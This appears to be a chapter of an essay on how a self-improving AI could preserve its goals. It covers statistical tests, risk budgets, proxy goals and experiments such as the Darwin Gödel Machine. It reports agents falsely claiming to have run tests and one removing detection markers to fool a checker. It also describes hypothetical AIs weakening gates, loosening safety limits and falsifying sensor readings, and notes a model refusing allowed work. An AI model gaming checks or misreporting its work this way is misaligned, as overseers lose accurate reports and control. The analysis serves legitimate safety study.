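Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proofs of the original Gödel machine with statistical tests and set one limit on the risk from the whole series. Suppose the AI accepts a 5 percent chance of ever adopting a rewrite that is not an improvement. One way to divide this budget is to give attempt number k a share of

5% / (k × (k + 1))

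The first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many attempts there are. The attempts don't have to be independent, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

The disadvantage is that the AI rejects more good rewrites as its error limits get stricter. In one of the paper's calculations, a test with up to 512 observations accepts a rewrite with a real gain of 0.10 in 29 percent of cases when the error limit is 5 percent. At the stricter limit for the tenth attempt, it accepts the same rewrite in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

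Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical problem, with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted rewrites after a quick screening on eight samples, 76.5 percent of runs included at least one rewrite that was no improvement. With the statistical test, none did, but the program needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Zero failures in 2,000 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.19 percent. An ordinary test with a 5 percent limit for each rewrite also had no failures and needed slightly fewer evaluations, so this experiment doesn't show that the shared budget was necessary.

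Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that such budgets eventually leave an AI with too few improvements it can accept. In this model, the AI gives each rewrite a score, but the scores of safe and harmful rewrites overlap. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart, and the AI is allowed to accept, on average, one in every million harmful rewrites. With the best possible cutoff, it would then accept only about 87 in every million safe rewrites. A sound proof-based check that recognises half of the safe rewrites would accept about 500,000.

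Even one expected failure is too many for a friendly AI. With a limit of 0.01 expected failures, the same calculation gives about two accepted rewrites in a million.

These figures depend on how much the AI learns about each rewrite. If it could average 25 independent measurements, the centres would be five standard deviations apart, and with a budget of one failure it could accept about 600,000 of the million safe rewrites. The result is therefore a strong argument against relying on one quick test but a weaker one against testing in general, although a blind spot shared by all 25 measurements would remove most of the benefit of averaging them.

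### Learning from limited data

Testing works only if results on limited data carry over to new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves when this remains true for an agent that changes how it learns.

The analysis starts from a standard guarantee in learning theory. Whatever process generates the data, an agent with enough examples will, with high probability, find a model almost as good as the best one available to it. Whether this holds depends on the capacity of the set of available models. One measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest group of examples for which the set contains a model matching every possible combination of yes-or-no labels.

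Their theorem is that the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if all the models the agent can ever reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because even if each version has only one model, and so a capacity of zero, an agent that can move through infinitely many such versions may be able to match any data.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with polynomials. Suppose the AI that runs the water supply uses a temperature reading, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, to predict whether a pipe will burst. It predicts a burst whenever a polynomial in the temperature is positive. Polynomials of degree up to d have a capacity of d + 1. Raising the degree can't worsen the best fit to past data, because the new set includes all the old polynomials. With records of 20 days at different temperatures, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any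 pattern of bursts, even one decided by coin tosses.

If the AI judges itself by how well it fits its records, every increase in the degree of its polynomials can look like progress, or at least do no visible harm. But once it can match any record, a perfect match is no evidence that it will predict the next burst. A fixed limit on the degree restores the guarantee, but a different training algorithm doesn't, because it only changes how the AI searches the same polynomials.

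The proof uses two classical results. If the capacity is finite, a single limit on how far measured error can differ from true error holds for all the models. If the capacity is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a larger set of cases that the models can label in every possible way, so the agent may learn nothing about the remaining cases from the examples it has seen.

### The two-gate rule

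To stay on the safe side of this boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that a rewrite must pass two gates:

- **Validation:** on separate data, the new model's error must be lower than the current model's by at least 2ε plus a chosen margin. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error.
- **Capacity:** the new set of models must lie within a larger set that the designers fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

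The validation gate uses 2ε because the test may overstate the current model's error by ε and understate the new model's by ε. Suppose the current model has a measured error of 20 percent, and both ε and the margin are 1 percentage point. The new model must then have a measured error of 17 percent or less. Any model that passes has a true error at least 1 point lower than the current model's, unless the measurements were off by more than ε.

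With N validation examples and a probability p that the limit ε fails, ε is roughly proportional to

√((K + log(1/p)) / N)

If K is 100 and p is 1 percent, an ε of 1 percentage point takes about a million examples, ignoring a constant factor. Ten times the capacity requires almost ten times as many examples.

In return, the risk does not compound. The limit ε applies to every model in the fixed set at once, so the 1 percent chance that it fails covers the entire series of rewrites. The AI can also reuse the same validation data. The margin also limits the number of rewrites. If the true error starts at 20 percent and can't go below 5 percent, the AI can accept at most 15 rewrites that each lower it by a full percentage point.

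The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- All examples come independently from one fixed distribution, and the validation data are separate from the training data.
- The loss from any single error is bounded.
- The agent always picks the model that fits its training data best, or nearly best.
- It changes one kind of component at a time, or its designers have limited the capacity of all combinations together.
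- It sets the limits and margins before seeing the validation data.
- The gates themselves stay in force.

A fixed distribution is hard to assume when an AI improves itself rapidly, because a much more capable AI will face new situations. The last assumption is also hard to guarantee. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may have an incentive to weaken a gate that blocks its improvements, so the gate needs protection, and that protection must itself be protected. They do not claim to have solved this problem.

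A friendly AI that exceeded the capacity limit could no longer rely on this guarantee, but it might still learn well. Large neural networks often perform well on new data even when worst-case theory can't explain why.

The guarantee only limits errors in what the data measure, so it doesn't cover everything that matters about a successor. If the data are about burst pipes, the successor can pass both gates and still not care whether households get water.

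In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) extend their argument to human feedback. They warn that if an AI's capacity outgrows the amount of corrective feedback, it may learn each correction as an isolated exception, though its behaviour on familiar tests could still look fine. They recommend also testing how much a small batch of corrections changes the successor's behaviour in general.

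### How much risk is a gain worth?

All of this testing delays the benefits of a better successor. A few simple models can show how the choice between testing and speed depends on the assumptions. Their numbers are invented, so they do not predict what a real AI would do.

Suppose an AI gives its present prospects a value of 1. A rewrite raises this to 1 + g if the goals survive, and leaves nothing of value if they don't. An AI that values gains linearly, so that twice the result is worth twice as much, accepts the rewrite if (1 − δ)(1 + g) is greater than 1. This means that

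δ < g / (1 + g)

The AI accepts any risk below about 9.1 percent for a gain of 10 percent. After ten gambles at this limit, its goals have a 39 percent chance of having survived. If they have, the value has grown to about 2.6 times its starting level, so the average is unchanged. After fifty gambles, the chance of survival is below 1 percent, and the value if the goals survive is about 117 times the starting level.

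The AI makes no mistake in this calculation, but most people would not want to depend on it. Other assumptions make it more careful:

- If it values results by their square root, it accepts a risk of at most 4.7 percent for the same gain.
- If a successor with the wrong goals would do ten times as much harm as the present AI does good, the limit is 0.9 percent.
- If its goal has a natural maximum, the limit shrinks as the AI improves. An AI that already supplies 95 percent of households could never accept a risk above 5 percent, even for a perfect successor.

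So an AI with a limited goal has less reason to take risks than one that always sees ten percent more to gain. A friendly AI might have either kind of goal, depending on what it considers good.

### How long should an AI check?

In this model, the AI can reduce the risk before it decides. Suppose the initial risk is δ₀, and τ (tau) weeks of checking reduce it to

δ₀ × e^(−kτ)

Here k measures how effective the checks are. If k is 0.5, each week removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk. Delay costs a share h of the total value per week, so the AI wants to minimise the sum of the remaining risk and hτ. It should stop when another week of checking would cost more than the risk it removes, which happens at

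τ = ln(kδ₀/h) / k

If h is at least kδ₀, no amount of checking is worthwhile. The table shows the results for an initial risk of 10 percent and a k of 0.5.

| Cost of delay per week (h) | Best checking time | Remaining risk | Chance that goals survive ten such rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.2 weeks | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 4.6 weeks | 1% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.8 weeks | 4% | 66% |
| 5% | None | 10% | 35% |

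Whenever checking is worth the delay, the AI checks a rewrite until the remaining risk falls to h/k. A more dangerous rewrite gets a longer check, but the AI accepts the same remaining risk. When the loss from delay is 0.5 percent, that risk is far above the one in 100,000 needed for a thousand rewrites.

The result also depends on whether the AI knows the initial risk, because an overconfident AI can skip the checks that might have corrected its estimate. Suppose the loss from delay is 0.5 percent per week, and the AI believes a rewrite has a 1 percent risk when the real risk is 10 percent. It concludes that no checking is worthwhile and takes the full 10 percent risk.

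The exponential formula overstates how quickly checking reduces risk. At the same k, it takes about 18 weeks to reduce the risk from 10 percent to one in 100,000. This would take more than 380 years if the risk instead fell as δ₀/(1 + kτ), which is closer to how the upper limit on risk falls as the number of trials without a failure grows. Under this second formula, if the loss from delay is 0.5 percent per week, the AI would check for 4.3 weeks and accept a remaining risk of 3.2 percent. Better methods of checking may therefore matter more than additional weeks of it.

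### What makes waiting expensive

One drawback of delay is losing the good that a better successor could already be doing. If some households have no water, each week of testing leaves them without it for another week. This loss can be small compared with a long future. For an AI that cares equally about each of the next thousand years, one week is about 0.002 percent of the total. In the exponential model, such an AI would test for nearly 16 weeks and accept a risk of 0.004 percent.

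Discounting can reverse this. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, postponing everything by a week reduces its value by 6.8 percent. No checking is worthwhile once that loss reaches 5 percent, so an AI this impatient would adopt the rewrite immediately, even without a competitor.

Delay is more harmful if a rival may take control of the future first, and how much more depends on the rival's goals as well as its speed. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each week that a rival AI gains a decisive lead, and that this would destroy everything the friendly AI values. Each week of delay then brings an expected loss of 5 percent of that value, and the friendly AI does no checking. If the rival would preserve 80 percent of what the friendly AI values, the expected loss is only 1 percent per week. The friendly AI then checks for 3.2 weeks and accepts a risk of 2 percent.

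Two friendly AIs can also push each other into taking risks. If both stop checking their successors in order to get ahead, neither gains a lead, but each now has a 10 percent risk of losing its goals. Both would be better off if each could confirm that the other was also waiting. Programs that can read each other's code, like the ones Critch studied, might be able to confirm this more easily than companies can.

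Turchin divides self-improvement into "evolution", meaning gradual changes such as learning, better hardware and new subprograms, and "revolution", meaning radical changes to an AI's architecture, goal system or main algorithm. Revolutions bring most of the gains but are risky and unpredictable. A young AI urgently needs an advantage over its creators and other AIs, so Turchin expects it to favour revolutions and thinks many AIs will fail as a result. A mature AI with no serious rivals would prefer slow and safe changes.

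An AI that maximizes expected utility should risk a radical rewrite if the threat it faces is serious enough. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of achieving its goals without the rewrite. With the rewrite, it has a 50 percent chance of keeping its goals and then a 90 percent chance of achieving them, or 45 percent overall, so it should take the risk. If the threat disappears and the chance without the rewrite rises to 95 percent, the same AI should refuse, even though its goals and its caution haven't changed.

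More pressure does not always lead to more radical rewrites. Turchin adds that an AI with very little time may postpone a revolution because revolutions take time to prepare. The claim about young AIs is also a conjecture, unsupported by data or a detailed model. But it points to a real weakness in relying on a friendly AI's caution, since a rival can make recklessness the better choice without changing the AI's goals.

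### Cooperating with people or declining to improve

One reply is that a friendly AI has options that an unfriendly one lacks. To build a safe successor, either would have to solve much the same problem that its creators faced. An unfriendly AI would have to do so in secret, while a friendly one could share its test results, ask people to look for mistakes, and use their computers and knowledge. It also wouldn't have to hurry to escape from its creators. Turchin notes that an AI aligned with its organisation may outperform a rebellious one, which has to spend resources on escaping and hiding.

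People could help by noticing a blind spot shared by all of the AI's own checks, or by persuading or forcing rivals to slow down, so that the AI would lose less by waiting. But human review also adds delay, and it becomes less useful as successors get harder for people to understand. Cooperation with people is therefore likely to help most in the early generations.

The AI could also decline to improve, or limit itself to safer changes. Turchin roughly estimates that about 30 separate kinds of improvement, each doubling an AI's power, would together make it a billion times more powerful, even without recursive self-improvement. This assumes that all the gains multiply, which is doubtful. Still, a friendly AI might achieve a lot without changing its core, although Turchin warns that learning can also change how an AI interprets its goals.

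If the first AI really is friendly and judges risks well, people may not have to solve the safety problem in advance for every later generation, because the AI would stop when it could no longer make a safe successor. But an AI that underestimates the risk won't know when to stop, and one that stops while a reckless rival continues may just let the rival shape the future instead. Stopping is therefore a much better option for an AI that is well ahead or whose rivals have also agreed to stop.

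## When a friendly AI approximates or simplifies its own goals

An AI that proves or tests whether a successor is safe has to know what its own goals require. A chess program can check for checkmate instantly, but working out whether an outcome is good for people is much harder. An AI with limited computation may therefore have good reason to replace its full goals with something simpler.

### What it costs to apply human values

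*Position Paper* (2025), which argues against expecting perfect alignment, notes that values are extremely hard to define quantitatively and consistently across all behaviours and cultures. Even a perfect definition might take too much computation to use. The extreme case is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The definition takes only a few lines, but applying it literally would require working out what billions of people would want under those conditions.

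Suppose the AI simulated eight billion people thinking for one extra year, and that each simulation took 10¹⁵ operations per second of thought. (Estimates for the human brain vary widely.) A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need eight million years to answer a single question. Most critics of the proposal have doubted its feasibility, according to *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014).

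An AI could take shortcuts in working out its goal, just as people can often guess what a friend would want after more thought, but it would then be acting on an estimate of that goal. Hibbard points out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent must apply its utility function to its own model of the world. Limited experience and computation make the model imperfect, which makes the utilities imperfect too. The agent may therefore violate its designers' intentions even if they stated them correctly.

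An AI that asks people about its goals is still constrained by limits on computation. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) proves that for agents with limited computation, the communication needed to reach agreement can grow exponentially with the number of tasks and agents.

### Omohundro's three exceptions

Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals has three exceptions. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro explains that they all arise because an AI's utility function is physically stored somewhere:

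- **Goals that refer to themselves.** An agent might want to maximize the time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. It would do best by changing the function to zero. Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a system.
- **Goals that take up significant storage.** An agent might delete parts of its utility function that it doesn't expect to use.
- **Goals that other agents can see.** An agent might add a desire for revenge to make its threats credible. Omohundro credits this case to the researcher Carl Shulman.

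Omohundro thought the storage case was "probably not so likely". That seems right for literal storage, even with complex human values. A million-terabyte record of them would fit into a very large data centre, and an AI undergoing an intelligence explosion would soon have more space than it needed.

An AI uses computation every time it consults its goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a "resource balance principle", under which a system should divide its resources so that a small addition to any use would add the same expected utility. Working out what its goals imply is one way an AI can use computation, and it may not be the most useful.

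For example, the full goal of an AI that runs a town's water supply might include detailed rules for sharing water fairly in a drought. If droughts occur on one day in a thousand, and the rules raise the value of such a day by 0.5, they add an average of 0.0005 per day. If the AI could use the same computation to improve every day by 0.001, it should not consult the rules every day.

The AI would do better still to store the rules and look them up when a drought begins, which works because it can recognise a drought. This helps less in a situation nobody foresaw, where the AI would have to notice that something missing from its simplified goal had started to matter.

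### Changing goals under threat

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an AI will usually change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its present goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. If others couldn't observe its goals, it could simply behave as if they had changed.

In the blackmail scenario, an AI realises that a group could force it to give in by threatening to kill many people. It therefore gives itself an enormous penalty for giving in to blackmail and makes sure potential blackmailers know this.

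Suppose that, measured by the AI's original goal, giving in to a blackmailer loses 10 points and the threatened attack would lose 100. Without the penalty, the AI gives in and loses 10 each time. With a penalty of 1,000 for giving in, it always refuses, so a rational blackmailer leaves it alone. If 5 percent of blackmailers attacked anyway, the average loss would be 5. If more than 10 percent did, the average loss would exceed 10 and adding the penalty would be a mistake. The penalty really changes the AI's goal, because the AI would now let an attack happen when its original goal favoured giving in.

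Miller and colleagues admit that blackmail is hard to define. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until you pay is also making a demand, so an AI with too broad a penalty on blackmail might refuse ordinary bargains. They also consider threats of vast but extremely unlikely harm. One defence is for the AI to stop caring about such unlikely disasters, but that would be dangerous for a friendly AI.

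Changes to an AI's goals that each seem reasonable can add up to a terrible one. In another of their examples, an AI that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two equally. A powerful newcomer then threatens war unless they adopt its own goal of making thumbtacks and eliminating paperclips. If war would leave 100 of each, and surrender would leave 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then by the shared goal war is worth 100 and surrender 150, so they surrender. The original paperclip maximizer has agreed to both changes and now wants to destroy paperclips.

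The AI could have prevented this by accepting the first change only with a rule that any later change must also be an improvement by its original goal. However, allies may trust it less if its old goals still limit what it can agree to.

An AI that is far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to make such changes, so in a fast intelligence explosion this exception would matter mostly in the early generations, while people or rivals could still stop the AI. Simplifying its goals to save computation could matter for much longer.

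### The best system for its resources

Omohundro calls a limited system "rationally shaped" if a rational designer would choose it over every other system within the same limits. Each system has a set of internal states, a rule for moving between them when an input arrives, and a rule for choosing an action in each state. The designer picks the system that maximizes

Σ U(S₁, …, Sₙ) × P(S₁, …, Sₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ)

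U is the designer's utility for a sequence of inputs S, and P is the probability of that sequence given the system's actions A. The sum covers all possible sequences.

The utility function appears in the designer's calculation, but it need not appear anywhere in the system. Omohundro's examples show how this changes as resources grow:

- With almost no computation, the best system always does the same thing. If food is always on the left and electric shocks are on the right, it always moves left.
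- With slightly more, it reacts to its current input. On a grid with food in the middle, it moves left when it is too far right, and so on.
- Next comes simple learning. Faced with two levers whose payoffs it doesn't know, the system tries both and then sticks with the one that seems better.
- With more resources still, it builds models of its surroundings, uses them to plan, and eventually reasons about how to use its own thinking time.

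The system that always moves left has no concept of food, but no other system would serve the designer better as long as the food stays where it is. A system that plans needs a goal so that it can compare outcomes, but the best goal to give it may differ from the designer's.

### Experiments with a different internal goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with simple learning agents. In most of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms on a small grid, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible.

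In one experiment, the grid has three dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches the same square, and can't remember which corridors it has already checked. Sorg and colleagues compared a reward for eating alone with a mixed reward, which also favoured actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place. At the average rates they measured, 200,000 steps would bring these results:

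| Type of bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Gets a reward only for eating | 2 |
| Acts at random | 1,200 |
| Gets the best mixed reward | 14,900 |
| Has no such limits and tracks where the worm could be | 23,100 |

The best mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. A bird with these weights ate thousands of times as many worms as a bird that cared only about eating.

In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The mixed reward helped at intermediate limits, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to find a worm from any square.

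Other kinds of limits gave similar results. When the bird's model of the world was wrong in one area, a reward that discouraged it from visiting places where its predictions were poor raised its average from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step. A reward tuned for this world also worked well in a different one, where a fan blew the bird off course.

These worlds are tiny, and the researchers found the best rewards by simulating many candidates and scoring them by the designer's goal. An AI would need to simulate its successor well to choose the successor's reward this way. The researchers also chose a new reward for each planning depth, so the experiments don't show what happens when an agent becomes more capable and keeps its old reward.

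Still, they give a bounded friendly AI a good reason to build a successor with a proxy goal, a simpler goal that takes less computation and usually leads to similar actions. The AI would do this because it cares about the full goal. The theorem that a perfect agent preserves its goals doesn't rule this out, since it covers only agents that always find the best action.

### How a useful proxy becomes harmful

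Suppose the water AI's full goal is to supply clean water to as many households as possible. Its proxy is the share of pipe sensors that report clean water at normal pressure. The table lists its options, from easiest to hardest to find.

| Option | Sensors that report clean water | Households with clean water |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Repair leaks | 88% | 87% |
| Replace pumps | 93% | 92% |
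| Redesign the network | 97% | 96% |
| Divert water to streets with sensors | 99% | 60% |
| Falsify the readings and stop maintaining the pipes | 100% | 10% |

Assessing an option takes one unit of computation with the proxy and two with the full goal. The AI works down its list of options until it runs out of computation, then picks the best one it has found.

| Units of computation | Households supplied if the AI uses the proxy | Households supplied if it uses the full goal |
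|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 80% |
| 4 | 96% | 87% |
| 5 | 60% | 87% |
| 6 | 10% | 92% |
| 8 | 10% | 96% |

With four units or fewer, the AI is right to use the proxy. The two measures rank the first four options in the same order and never differ by more than one percentage point, so a test on those options would reveal no problem. With six units, the same proxy leads to disaster, even though nobody has changed the goal and the AI has made no mistake in pursuing it. Omohundro warns that weak systems can have harmful motivations they cannot yet act on, and that designers should care about these from the start.

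Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a similar failure in an AI that maintains a power grid's software. Its goal is to have few outages and pass simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could rule out both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

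An example's result can depend on the numbers chosen, so more general results are useful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an AI whose fixed goal leaves out at least one thing that people value. It assumes that resources are limited and that increasing any one thing far enough takes away more value than it adds. If something the goal omits can fall low enough, pursuing the goal eventually makes people worse off than at the start, with no limit on how much worse. This holds whichever optimization method the AI uses.

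Their example is a system that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of the amounts can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose these start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and quality, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. If it continues until revenue and quality reach 7.1, the other two fall to zero and the total drops to 14.1, even though the proxy has risen the whole time.

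Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a fixed goal about outcomes must contain to be safe for a very capable AI. Let s be the lowest average score on people's true goal that counts as safe, and let v be roughly the score the AI would get by pursuing an arbitrary goal. Let p be the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. The goal must then contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

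(1/p) × [s log₂(s/v) + (1−s) log₂((1−s)/(1−v))]

The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p reflects the need for alternatives in case the AI can't attain a particular safe outcome.

If s is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the result is only about four million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they think specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and the goal might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. For that to be true, safe outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extension allows for groups of similar outcomes, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Human values must have more structure than this, since each person's values fit into one brain.

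The amount of information in a goal is also less of a problem when an AI passes the goal to a successor than when people pass it to an AI, because an AI can easily copy its full goal into the successor. The successor still needs enough computation to apply it.

In the same model, a poor proxy can be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove, under mild conditions, that even with a tiny amount of information, some proxy optimized to some level does better than acting with no information. The proof doesn't show how to find that level, and an AI that keeps improving itself won't stay there unless something limits how hard it optimizes.

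### Friendliness as a weight or as a constraint

An AI could try to protect what its proxy leaves out by adding friendliness to its successor's goal as a separate term. For example, the successor could maximize

100 × F + G

Suppose an AI scores each plan as 100F + G, where F is 1 if the plan respects people's interests and 0 if it doesn't, and G is the AI's output. If the most productive friendly plan has an output of c, and disregarding people would raise this by half, the friendly plan scores 100 + c and the unfriendly one scores 1.5c. The AI switches to the unfriendly plan once c exceeds 200. If c starts at 1 and doubles every generation, that happens after eight generations. If the weight on F is 1,000 instead of 100, it happens after eleven. Each tenfold increase in the weight delays the switch by only three or four generations.

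If friendliness is a constraint, the AI considers only plans with F = 1 and picks the most productive of them. It never switches, however capable it becomes. After eight doublings, it produces 128 fewer units of output than it would if it switched, and this gap doubles with every further generation.

A weighted sum doesn't always fail this way. If the AI could never gain more than 100 units by disregarding people, giving them a weight of 100 would always be enough. Diminishing returns can also protect people's share. Suppose the AI divides its resources between people and its other projects, and values each share by its logarithm. If people have 1 percent of the total weight, they get 1 percent of the resources however capable the AI becomes, which could eventually be a vast amount. This works for benefits that the AI can divide up, but not for a requirement such as leaving people alive.

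Constraints also have problems. Almost every action carries some risk of harm, so a constraint that allowed no risk would forbid nearly everything. If it allowed a small risk in each generation, the risks could add up over repeated rewrites. A constraint also provides no way to choose when every option violates it. And if it relies on a proxy for friendliness, such as sensor readings, a capable AI can satisfy it without being friendly.

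The AI may also have a reason to look for ways around a constraint. Omohundro imagines an AI whose designers give it a revulsion to changing its own code. The AI could build other agents to run the improved code. A constraint on friendliness would likewise have to cover what the AI's successors do. Otherwise, the AI could satisfy the constraint itself but build a successor that violates it.

### Keeping the full goal on record

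An AI that uses a proxy can keep its full goal on record and derive a new proxy from it for each generation, much as Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward for each planning depth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can work. In their model, people periodically give the AI a new proxy made up of whatever matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources and the world changes slowly enough between updates. In the recommendation example, an update when all four amounts are at 5 would show that they now matter equally, so the system should stop. If revenue and quality go from 1 to 7.1 before the next update, that update comes too late to prevent the damage.

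The updates also depend on how the successor uses the proxy. If the proxy is its utility function, the successor has the usual reason to protect it and would evaluate a return to the full goal as a loss. The water AI's successor would rate its falsified readings as success. To avoid this, the successor has to keep the full goal as its utility function and use the proxy as a quick estimate of that goal.

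A friendly AI should derive each new proxy from its full goal, not from the previous proxy. Suppose each derivation preserves 98 percent of what matters in its source. If each proxy is derived from the one before, the fiftieth preserves only about 36 percent of what matters in the full goal, compared with 98 percent if it is derived from the full goal directly.

All this takes computation, which the proxy was supposed to save. In the water example, the AI could screen its options with the proxy and then check the top-ranked one against the full goal. With six units of computation, it can screen four options and check the best, which supplies 96 percent of households, a better result than it could get with either measure alone. But if it screens all six options, the two most harmful rank highest, so it has to check three before it settles on the redesign. That takes 12 units in total, as many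 as assessing every option by the full goal. The proxy therefore saves less computation as the AI gets better at finding harmful plans.

When an AI's goal is based on human values, an early version may be unable to do even one full check, because it has only an estimate of what people would want. Later versions can improve the estimate, which is a strong reason to keep the original goal on record. But greater ability also helps them find plans that exploit the remaining errors, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger. If they have to ask people to improve the estimate, that also takes time, which is scarcest in the last generations of an intelligence explosion.

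## What experiments on self-modifying AI systems have found

The water-supply AI in the previous sections is imaginary, but researchers have built AI systems that rewrite parts of themselves over several generations. Although none is anywhere near an intelligence explosion, researchers can use them to check which of the failures described so far happen in practice.

### What today's systems change in themselves

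A typical self-improving system consists of a large language model and the software around it. This software includes the model's instructions (prompts), a memory of earlier tasks, tools such as a file editor, and the code that connects these parts. Editing it takes much less computation than retraining the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Many systems therefore rewrite the software and leave the weights unchanged.

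Some systems also change parts of the process they use to improve themselves. Promptbreeder, from 2023, evolves both its task prompts and the prompts it uses to rewrite them. Pu and colleagues don't count this as fully recursive, because a fixed procedure still controls how the rewriting prompts change. Hyperagents, a newer system, can also edit its own improvement procedure.

Some parts of a self-modifying AI system usually stay fixed. In Pu and colleagues' example of a recursive coding agent, people set the task, the budget and the criteria for accepting a change, and these stay the same throughout. Fixing the criteria is an important protection, because an AI that could rewrite them could make any change count as an improvement. But such experiments therefore leave out a worrying part of the full scenario, where each successor decides for itself what counts as better.

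According to Pu and colleagues, researchers studying systems that revise their own improvement procedure focus more on whether the systems become more capable than on whether they keep their safety rules.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025. In place of proofs, it uses a loop of edits and tests, starting with a single simple coding agent:

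1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent edits its own code, based on a record of a task it failed.
3. The edited agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The archive keeps weaker agents because a change that lowers the score today may lead to a better design later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source software, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout, and much of the gain came from practical changes, such as better tools for editing files and generating several solutions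 before picking one.

The system improved less when the researchers removed the archive or had an unchanging agent make all the edits. The second comparison is more relevant to recursive self-improvement because it suggests that better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents.

The system also gamed one of its measures. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool, such as a test of their code, when they hadn't. The researchers tried to stop this by scoring agents with a program that looked for false claims in their logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the program used to detect them. This is much like the water AI falsifying its sensor readings, and the agent needed no great intelligence to do it. The researchers found the trick because they could read every change in the archive, which would be much harder with millions of changes or with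 code that people don't understand.

### A good score does not mean good descendants

Test scores can mislead even when nobody games them. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues identify a mismatch between how well a coding agent performs and how much its descendants improve. Suppose agent A solves 40 percent of its tasks and its descendants average 41 percent, while agent B solves 35 percent and its descendants average 50 percent. A search that favours high scores will keep building on A.

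The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the scores of its descendants. These scores aren't available in advance, so it estimates them from the descendants it has already built. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, it found better agents than earlier methods did, in less time. The paper also shows that a system with exact ratings would match the original Gödel machine, so the practical difficulty is in estimating them.

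The rating covers only coding ability, but safety probably has the same problem. A successor could pass every safety test and still tend to produce unsafe successors, for instance because it writes code that is hard to check. An AI could test for this by building several generations of descendants in a sealed environment before adopting a rewrite. That would multiply the computation needed to judge each successor, and the AI would still learn nothing about later generations.

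### Failures that persist across generations

A program's safety is easier to judge when the rules are exact. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used small programs that may act only with permission. Language models repeatedly edited these programs to make them run more efficiently or easier to maintain. The researchers used a separate record of each program's actions to check whether it had done anything unauthorised and whether it had completed the work it was allowed to do, so a program couldn't pass by refusing everything.

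A program can save computation by checking permission less often. The original program checks before every action. An optimized version stores the last answer and checks again only when the user's access token changes, and this version passes all the tests. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which someone else can revoke without changing the token. After a permission is revoked, the optimized program keeps acting because it relies on the stored answer, which is no longer a reliable proxy for current permission.

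Three language models each edited programs for four generations in 24 separate histories. The researchers then introduced a new rule of this sort. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were unsafe in 22 of its 24 histories. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse work they were allowed to do, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. The original program also stayed correct in every history. A stronger model may find more shortcuts, each relying on an assumption that can later fail, but three models are too few to establish this.

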